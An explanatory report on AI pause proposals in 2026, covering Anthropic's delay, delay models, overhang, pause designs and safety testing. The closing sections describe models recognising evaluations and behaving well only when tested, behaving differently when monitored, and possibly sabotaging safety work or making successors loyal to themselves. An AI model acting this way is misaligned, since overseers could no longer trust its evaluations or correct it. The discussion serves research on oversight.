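which means q must exceed about 57%. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If Anthropic were no safer than its rivals, both would have a 60% chance and any positive q would justify stopping. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much safer Anthropic really is, and how likely others are to follow.

Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race as well. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so copying them wouldn't be enough. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though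 less effectively.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore wants a pause in AI research followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. Lifland still values the 14-day wait as practice. A company that has tried a short wait will have learned how to define which models the wait covers and which research it forbids.

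Other critics doubt that Anthropic paused much at all. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models, would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway, and was simply calling a normal gap in its schedule a pause. A third commenter replies that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. InfoQ reports that when Altman shared OpenAI's own safety proposals that day, one user accused the company of asking the whole industry to slow down so that OpenAI's models would look less bad.

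### What outsiders will be able to check

Anthropic announced its delay after it had begun, so nobody had a chance to rush training beforehand, but outsiders also never saw the original schedule. Telling a real delay from a normal gap would require seeing the company's plans from before the decision, including its intended start date in November and its intended use of the chips. Johnson reports that evaluators from three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They may be able to check those plans, although METR's evaluators would need the company's permission to publish anything confidential.

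In January Anthropic will either begin pretraining or extend the delay. Neither choice will prove much by itself. The company could start on time because the safety work went well or because it gave in to competition, and it could extend the delay because it takes its standard seriously or because the chips arrived late. Knowing what standard Anthropic set in November, and how far short of it the company was then and in January, would help in interpreting the decision.

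The effect on when the model arrives will be even harder to measure. If the interval between generations normally varies by a month or more, nobody can confidently attribute six weeks of one interval to the delay. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the extra security work prevented a theft.

It should be easier to see whether other companies copy the 14-day wait. Lotz reports that on the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If the race to the top works as Amodei hopes, OpenAI and Google should adopt waiting periods too. The wait is also the only 2026 training measure with a fixed end. Each time it applies, Anthropic could publish what its staff learned during the wait and whether they changed anything before using the model in the research.

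## Models of how much delay an AI pause produces

Estimates of how much an AI pause delays a capability come from mathematical models of how chips, people and existing AI systems combine to produce better AI systems. No one has yet been able to test these models against a real pause. Their outputs are highly uncertain, and changing one assumption about what limits research can change the estimated delay from weeks to zero.

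### What is left of a pause

AI models improve mainly because companies train them on more and faster chips, researchers find algorithms that get more out of each chip, and developers collect or generate better training data. Most pauses stop only part of this. If a law halted pretraining for six months, chip factories would keep running and researchers could keep testing ideas on small models. The first model trained after the pause would then be better than the one its developer would have trained on the day the pause began.

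The retained delay is therefore usually shorter than the pause:

retained delay = T × (1 − f)

A pause of length T delays the next capability by T × (1 − f), where f is the share of normal progress that continues during the pause or that developers make up afterwards. Suppose half of all progress comes from better algorithms, and researchers keep finding them at 80% of the usual rate during the pause. That preserves 40% of normal progress. The other half comes from bigger training runs, which stop, but after the pause developers use their new chips to make up 60% of what they missed. That recovers another 30%, so f is 0.7, and a six-month pause delays the next capability by 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 months.

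If everything stops and nobody catches up, f is 0 and a six-month pause causes six months of delay. If a pause scared off investors and research recovered slowly, f might be negative. At f = −0.5, a six-month pause would cause nine months of delay.

A very strict pause would probably still leave f above zero. The AI Futures Project has considered making companies use all their chips to serve customers, which would leave none for training or experiments. It warns that companies might generate and save training data beforehand, and that engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run the models they already had.

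### Whether progress jumps back to trend

Chips, algorithms and data that pile up during a pause form an overhang. People who worry about overhang expect a burst of progress when the pause ends. The burst would shorten the delay that the pause produces, and it would also be dangerous because safety researchers and everyone else would have less time with each new model before the next one arrived.

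The size of the burst depends on how fast the inputs grow. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that the computing power available for AI grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that resumed training after six months could use 1.7 times as much computing power as before, and after a five-year ban about 170 times as much, if chip purchases had continued. Ideas also accumulate during a pause. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes restricting a new model's use inside the company but letting training continue, partly because delaying training would create an overhang of algorithms.

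Other technologies offer little precedent for such a burst. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth then brought progress back to it. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry elsewhere, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They didn't quite reach the old trend, and progress soon paused again.

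Fibre-optic cables did jump back to trend after a pause, but the cause of that pause was technical, because the next generation needed three design changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while producers abroad presumably kept improving their methods, and then lifted the ban completely. AI Impacts couldn't find usable production cost figures, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

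The several hundred graphs are weaker evidence against overhang than their number might suggest. A technology can only jump back after a pause if it was paused, and few of these were paused for outside reasons. The burst of Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 also looked rather like an overhang, though it was a rise in activity and the graphs measure performance.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons overhang might be rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions, as they did with most of the moratoria that began with a fixed length. A ban also reduces the excitement that brings money and talented people into a field. And AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve them if AI training stopped.

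These are good reasons to doubt that AI would catch up fully after a five-year ban. They hardly apply to a six-week pause, which is too short to make people change careers or companies cancel chip factories. So f may well be higher for a short pause than for a long one.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes further and argues that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in investment. Progress in the short run depends on investors' momentum, in this view, and would be hard to restart. This would make the retained delay longer than the pause. wolajacy wants superintelligence built and counts this against pausing, though someone who wanted more time could count it in favour. Investors seemed unworried by Anthropic's six-week delay, but a long worldwide ban might frighten them much more.

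The AI Futures Project still takes overhang seriously for international agreements, which might last for years. It compares the unused chips to "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast burst if the agreement collapsed.

### How the AI Futures Model works

Most recent estimates of how much delay an AI pause produces come from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project built to forecast when AI will automate its own development. The model measures progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling the software's efficiency therefore counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

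Software efficiency improves through research, which needs people, AI models that do some of the work, and chips for running experiments. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, but more capable models also do more and better research. If this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty, progress speeds up sharply, which forecasters call a takeoff or an intelligence explosion.

The forecasters then must decide how much effective compute each milestone requires. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group first estimated the compute required for this milestone using the length of coding task that AI could complete. They came to see this as a serious weakness because nobody knows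 how long a task an Automated Coder would have to complete, or whether any finite length would be enough.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up factor, estimate how often the result doubles, and extrapolate. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the remaining 0.5 doubles every six months, AI would make them twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year.

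The forecasters model a pause by restricting one input and comparing the milestone dates with those from an unrestricted run. A waiting period, for instance, means the AI models doing the research are older than they would otherwise be.

The milestone dates depend heavily on assumptions. ronbodkin's model is a variant of the AI Futures Model in which AI gets better only slowly at judging whether an improvement on a test reflects real value. It predicts that in February 2029 AI will begin to outperform top human experts at nearly everything. If AI learns this kind of judgement as quickly as the AI Futures Model assumes, the predicted date moves up to June 2027.

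That 20-month gap is much larger than the delay from any waiting period now under discussion. But a delay is the difference between two runs with the same assumptions, so some of the uncertainty about the dates cancels out. Uncertainty about how strongly better AI models speed up research doesn't cancel out, because a waiting period works by weakening that feedback.

### Estimates for six weeks, 14 days and 60 days

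Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effects of the measures that Amodei announced or recommended in November 2026. Gould and Bostock used the same model for two of the waiting periods.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait on each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
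| 14-day wait on each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait on each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait on each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait on each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait on each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

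A retained delay of two or three days out of 42 means f is between 0.93 and 0.95. Even if the delay were three times as long, Anthropic would keep or recover about four-fifths of its normal progress.

The two sets of estimates for waiting periods look consistent, since superintelligence comes after the other milestones and the delay grows with time. But their agreement doesn't confirm either set, because a mistake in the shared model would affect both. Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer waits are medians of wide distributions.

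These estimates of delay may be too high for the measures as companies would apply them in practice. For the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, and called this generous. Anthropic's rule is narrower and binds no other company.

### Why repeated waits add up

By these estimates, a 14-day wait on each new model slows a takeoff far more than a single six-week delay to pretraining, because the wait recurs and slows the feedback that drives the takeoff.

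During each wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. The delay from one wait is

L × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new model)

where L is the length of the wait. This is the retained-delay formula again, with f as the ratio of the two speeds. If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait costs only 1.3 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the wait costs seven days.

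Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. After finishing one model, the company needs 180 days to produce the next, 90 days for the one after that, and so on.

| Days to produce | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | 180 | 187 | 210 |
| Second | 90 | 97 | 120 |
| Third | 45 | 52 | 75 |
| Fourth | 22.5 | 29.5 | 45 |
| Total | 337.5 | 365.5 | 450 |

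A single 14-day wait would cause a delay of seven days, and four would cause a delay of 28. Because research speeds up, the same seven days would lengthen the work on the first model by 4% and on the fourth by 31%. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage of waiting periods, since they have the most effect if takeoff is fast and therefore risky. People who don't expect a fast takeoff can easily accept such a rule, because they would expect it to change little.

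With the 60-day wait, the old model finishes the work on the fourth new model after 45 days. The last 15 days of the wait don't lengthen that stage, so longer waits produce less delay per day of waiting. Gould and Bostock's estimates also fall, from 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait.

Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not buy the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. At 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, a full year of delay would require a wait of about 174 days on every model. In practice it would require more, because each added day of waiting produces less delay. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of nine months.

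### If chips are the bottleneck

All the estimates for waiting periods assume that better AI researchers produce much faster progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that progress in algorithms depends on the computing power available for experiments, so even the best researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. This assumption rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

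Whitfill and colleagues forecast the "time horizon" of AI, meaning the length of software task that it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth of A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the computing power for training, E is the computing power for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Because time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the equations imply that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of the time horizon. Its doubling time would rise from seven months to 14.

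As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in computing power. The time horizon rose with computing power roughly as the theory predicts, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

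Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model projects that AI that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would not slow progress in this model, because the equations don't include human or AI researchers. Halting experiments could slow progress a lot, but the exact effect of a short halt is hard to calculate, because the proportional rule describes growth after algorithms have adjusted to a change in computing power, and that adjustment takes months.

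A compromise is to count both inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a new model doubles the effective amount of research labour, and progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Withholding that model for 14 days then delays progress by 14 × (1 − 1/1.46), or 4.4 days. The true exponents for labour and chips are unknown, so the delay could be anywhere from zero, if only chips matter, to seven days, if only labour does.

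The more AI progress depends on chips, the stronger the case for limiting computing power directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making models more capable. They estimate that this cap would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year if it started in January 2027. In their example, a company without a cap spends 64% on this. By Greenblatt's equation, cutting that to 15% would nearly halve the speed of software progress, even if people and AI models did as much research work as before.

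elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period come later. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two.

However, delay may not be the most valuable use of extra chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Where catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed, taking computing power from customers early reduces that probability to 51%. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. But the model limits how long any capability can be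 delayed, so it provides little evidence about a long pause.

### How much a month buys when progress speeds up

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's evaluators had spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that on well-specified tasks the models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

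The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

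If the central estimate is right, progress that used to take a year now takes six months. Laws still take as long to write, and safety tests that require three weeks of a person's attention still take three weeks. To give people as much time per step of progress as they had before, Anthropic would have to stop all its research for half of every year.

Faster progress can also shrink a delay after the pause ends. Suppose a pause sets a company back by one month of research at today's speed. If research later runs twice as fast, the company can do that month's work in two weeks, which halves the delay.

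Whether a one-month pause delays AI by a full month depends on why research is speeding up. If research speeds up because new chips arrive on a fixed schedule, the chips arrive whether or not anyone paused. The work missed during the pause then gets done later at a faster pace, so the delay is less than a month. If better AI models cause the speedup, the pause postpones both the models and the speedup, and the delay is the full month.

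METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50% after accounting for growth in the company's research computing. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to give them more chips. A pause that slowed AI's contribution might therefore also slow the growth in computing.

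### Rivals who keep working

A pause by one developer can't delay a capability for the world by more than the time its nearest rival needs to get there:

delay for the world = the smaller of (the leader's retained delay, the rival's lag)

If a company leads its rival by three months and a pause sets it back six months, the pause delays the capability by at most three months. The rival then has it, so the pause mainly changes who gets it first.

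However, a rival can take longer to catch up if the leader stops, because it learns from the leader's work. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months in August 2026. But Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The group estimated that without new ones to copy, these companies would take about a year to catch up. A two-year American halt would then delay AI progress by roughly one year, whereas an agreement that included China might delay it by many.

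If Chinese spies can steal the best American model as soon as it exists, working at full speed gives the United States hardly any lead. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing research while quickly improving security might leave the country further ahead when the most powerful models arrive.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US lead over China in AI should be measured in computing power rather than months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this advantage matters more as AI models take over more of the research. On this view, the United States could slow down for a while and then outpace China again. Parrack recognizes that this could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls stopped working, or if the Americans misjudged their lead. The argument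 also concerns which country wins, rather than how much delay a pause produces. If the United States did race to regain its lead after slowing down, that would cancel some of the delay.

### Pausing now or later

A country or company can afford only so much delay before a rival catches up, so it matters when it uses it. The main argument for waiting is that later AI models could help with safety research. Suppose they eventually make a month of that research worth m months of today's, and let p be the probability that a pause saved for later really takes place. If both pauses would retain the same delay, saving it is better when

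p × m > 1

If AI made safety research five times as productive, a later pause would be better if it had more than a 20% chance of happening. For work that AI can't speed up, such as getting a treaty through a parliament, the productivity multiplier m stays close to 1 and an early pause is better.

The AI models that would help with research are also the ones people have most reason to distrust. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in keeping new models out of research, because this delays the point at which AI could sabotage safety work or shape its successor to serve its own ends. Still, the group thinks time is most valuable late in a takeoff, when the risks are higher and AI can contribute more. It therefore considers it a drawback that a constant cap on research computing produces most of its delay at lower levels of capability. A rule limiting research to models at least nine months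 old slows progress more at higher levels.

Those who want to act early doubt that p is very high. A government may change its mind, or debate whether the time has come to act until it is too late. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Lifland's estimates support this, since the small retained delays suggest that the measures now available are weak. Acting early also sets a precedent.

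Forecasts of a fast takeoff make waiting to pause look even riskier, because there may be no chance to pause later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, which would make the pause conditional.

In August, staff at the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether to slow AI development aggressively right away. Their median forecasts for the arrival of the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. They agreed that strong measures would make sense by the time it arrived, or immediately if it was very near, and that governments and companies should start testing moderate measures now.

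## What has to happen during an AI pause

If an AI pause delays the next dangerous capability by only days or weeks, its value depends mainly on what people do in the meantime. Amodei judges any slowdown by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" In 2023 he saw no good answer, but he now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong. Others would use the time to protect models from theft, write laws or negotiate with China. Some of this work fits into a few weeks, and some would take longer than any company could pause alone.

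### How long each task takes

Testing a finished model takes weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's 2025 code of practice for AI developers, which recommends at least 20 business days for most tests of large-scale risks. That is four calendar weeks, twice as long as Anthropic's wait. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, tested it for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. annawang would start with a legal minimum of ten days and perhaps raise it to 90, because more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly. Some appear only when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time or when a model remembers its earlier work.

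Fixing known security weaknesses can take a month or two. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. It stopped its riskiest tests until it had tightened limits on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, had made these changes by 1 October, so most testing could resume. The pause was tied to specific conditions, with people assigned to meet them, although AISI judged its own work.

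Anthropic used its delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That number doesn't show how much harder the model's weights are to steal, since one overlooked flaw may matter more than thousands of repaired ones. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are still far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, and gives no date by which they could.

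Nobody has solved alignment, so estimates of how much time the research needs are informed guesses. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland expects to need many years, and doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

Writing rules could take anything from days to years. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order a simple halt with almost no preparation, but would need much longer to set up a system that limits each company's risk. Larsen and Dean propose a cap on computing power, and would use the resulting year of delay to put a more durable system in place. That may be optimistic, given that American officials took 441 days to produce a policy on virus research that was due in 120.

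An agreement between rivals also requires verification, which means checking how another company or country is using its chips without seeing its secrets. For example, inspectors might infer from a data centre's electricity use whether it is training a model or serving customers. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that no such technology is mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people are working on it. The lack of mature tools affects the cost of a pause as well as its timing. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on for permitted work.

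Negotiating with China would probably take longest. The AI Futures Project expects it to be slower than domestic regulation because both governments would have to agree on details such as who the auditors are. The nuclear test talks that opened in 1958 took nearly five years to produce a partial ban. The United States could gain a year or so by pausing alone. If talks with China took as long as the test ban talks, that time would run out well before they finished, unless China also slowed down in the meantime.

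### What each design blocks

Companies traditionally test a product's safety just before selling it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is too late for powerful AI, because a company's own staff can misuse a model, the model can misbehave inside the company, and thieves can steal its weights as soon as they exist. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use. Most of the recent proposals therefore restrict what companies do with a model internally.

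Amodei's proposed law would apply to a new model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. For 60 to 90 days, the company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. A company might try to avoid the law by improving its model in many small steps and arguing that none of them was significant. The law would also have to cover models still in training, which may already outperform the previous generation.

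annawang's proposal deals with both problems. During training, the developer regularly saves a version of the model and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the auditor can later check that the model in use is the one that went through the wait. Until the wait is over, staff may use that version only for safety testing, though they can keep training it. The rule covers a model once it is substantially more capable than the last one to *complete* a wait. Ten small steps therefore count the same as one large one.

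Suppose training takes 12 weeks, the developer files a version every week and the wait is four weeks. When training ends, staff can already use the version from week 8, and they can start using the finished model in week 16. Because the waits overlap with training, the company's internal model is always at least four weeks old but rarely much older. In an emergency, such as when an AI model is already causing damage, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with it.

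The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule works in a similar way but is much stricter. No company could use a model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. Customers would probably get new models before the company's own researchers did, which would give the public more warning. Auditors would have to examine what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would put customers ahead of researchers directly, by letting companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on the company's capability index. Brinton's rule would give a company in a hurry to do research a reason to release a model too soon.

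Other proposals restrict how companies use their computing power. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a full pause, in which companies use all their chips to serve customers until the government has a rule that allows training to resume. Its next option would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A company could cheat by having a customer generate training data with its models and then buying the data. The group would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

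It is harder to stop a company from labelling capability research as safety research, because much work is both. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that did capability research there would pay for all of it, while every competitor could use the results. But companies might keep their best unpublished methods out of that research, which could make it less relevant to their real models. The group would start with a safety share of perhaps 5% to work out the details. Larsen and Dean instead count any work that improves capabilities towards their 15% cap, even if it also helps safety. Companies would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

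The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes slowing AI development only if a specified danger appears. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research posed severe risks. If a company crossed a risk threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to customer services, new applications or research that made further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Companies would not have to slow down over a danger that never arises, but the response could be weak, because in the more detailed version by Fist and colleagues, crossing a threshold only prompts the government to consider moving resources.

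Lifland also mentions Plan S, an international agreement set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, banned research towards superintelligence and tracked AI chips. The halt would last until AI development could proceed safely.

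Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the headline suggests, one objection is that existing systems may already have some of those traits. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

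| Design | What stops | How it ends | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal wait | Use of a much more capable model to improve later ones | After 60–90 days, unless an agency lengthens it | Many small improvements |
| Minimum test period | Internal use of each new version, except safety testing | 10–90 days after filing | Claiming that a model is too weak to be covered |
| Nine-month rule | AI research using newer models | When each model is nine months old | Disguising AI research as other work |
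| Full pause | Training and experiments | When a replacement rule is ready | Saving training data beforehand |
| Computing shares | Most capability research | When the government changes the shares | Mislabelling jobs |
| If-then pacing | The riskiest automated research | When further automation is safe enough | Keeping measured results just below the threshold |
| Safety case | Use of a model whose safety is in doubt | When auditors accept the company's argument | Putting pressure on auditors |
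| International agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | When AI development can proceed safely | Hidden chips, or methods that need fewer chips |

Nearly all these designs would need auditors with extensive access to the companies, and training them could take longer than some of the pauses.

### A safety judgement or a measurable cap

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Under a safety-case rule, a company that fails to convince its auditors has to stop until it can. Amodei's last principle for legislation is similar. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would block companies from training or deploying models that reached certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security, which someone would have to judge.

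A limit based on assessed risk would target danger rather than speed. If researchers caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, they would need to withdraw the model and fix the problem, but a cap on computing power would not require them to do either. A risk limit would also reward a company for choosing a safer method, even if that method was ten times less efficient. In August the AI Futures Project said its best guess at the ideal system was a maximum risk level assessed by outside experts.

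The group illustrates how high the permitted risk might be by supposing that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could lower this to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that allows each an average risk of about 1% a month, for a total of 40% after 17 months (1 − 0.99^(3 × 17)). By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Assessors would have to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of, say, 3% for an event that has never happened.

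Westover, writing on the AI Futures Project's blog in November, argues that no one yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would therefore rely on loose judgements, under pressure from companies to approve models, and dangerous work might continue with official approval. Unclear standards would also let regulators favour one company over another. Even a perfect assessment of each model's use would miss some dangers, such as theft of the model or the methods behind it. It could also discourage companies from running risky tests that would reveal what their models can do.

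Westover wants limits that take effect immediately and are simple to state. One option is to bar AI researchers from using models less than six months old, and another is to limit research computing to a tenth of the total expected at the end of 2026. By accepting such a limit now, a company visibly gives something up, which is more convincing to rivals than a promise to stop when things become dangerous. A cap also applies to every company equally. If an official took a bribe to overlook a violation, investigators could find the violation in the computing records, whereas bias in a risk assessment is hard to prove.

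Caps on computing power have practical problems too. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers them fairly easy to game. A cap can also stop harmless research while allowing a small, dangerous project that stays within the limit. Lifting the cap will eventually require the same judgement about safety that it was meant to avoid. Westover recognises this and includes developing a science of risk assessment among the tasks to work on while the cap is in place.

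Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about what to rely on first. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait is a measurable limit. Lifland welcomes it but would make it longer, and he also supports giving the government power to block dangerous models. Amodei wants a well-defined process for deciding which models to block, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements with today's methods.

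The wait sensibly combines a fixed period with an agency's judgement. The fixed period is a minimum that no company can argue down, and the agency can only extend it. Even if the agency approved everything, the minimum would still apply, so industry pressure could do less damage than under a rule based on judgement alone. But an overly cautious agency could extend the wait repeatedly, so the law would need to limit extensions or allow appeals.

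### What a short test can reveal

Some tests are limited by computing power rather than time. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 sessions. The chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If a model shows a behavior in one of every 10,000 tests, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% with 1,000 tests and about 95% with 30,000. If each test lasts an hour, 1,000 copies of the model can finish 30,000 tests in 30 hours. Reading the results takes longer. If software picks out 1% of the tests for people to check and each takes half an hour, five people need about four working days. A two-week pause is long enough for this if the company has already set aside the chips and the people.

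Some tests take just as long no matter how many copies of the model are running. A test of how a model behaves after three weeks of continuous work takes three weeks. Outside testers may also need several days to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model, and engineers have to repeat the tests after fixing a problem. A company can save time by testing earlier versions during training, but the finished model may behave differently.

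Longer testing doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise tests. If the model in the example recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in them, the danger would appear only once in 100,000 tests. The chance of seeing it in 30,000 tests would fall from 95% to 26%, and to zero if the model recognised every test.

There is evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The study told the models to look for tests, so it measures whether they can recognize tests, not how often they do so unprompted. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI has since found that models sometimes behave differently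 depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

Testers can learn more from each session if they can follow a model's reasoning. Developers typically have a second AI model read the first one's actions and the text in which it plans them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

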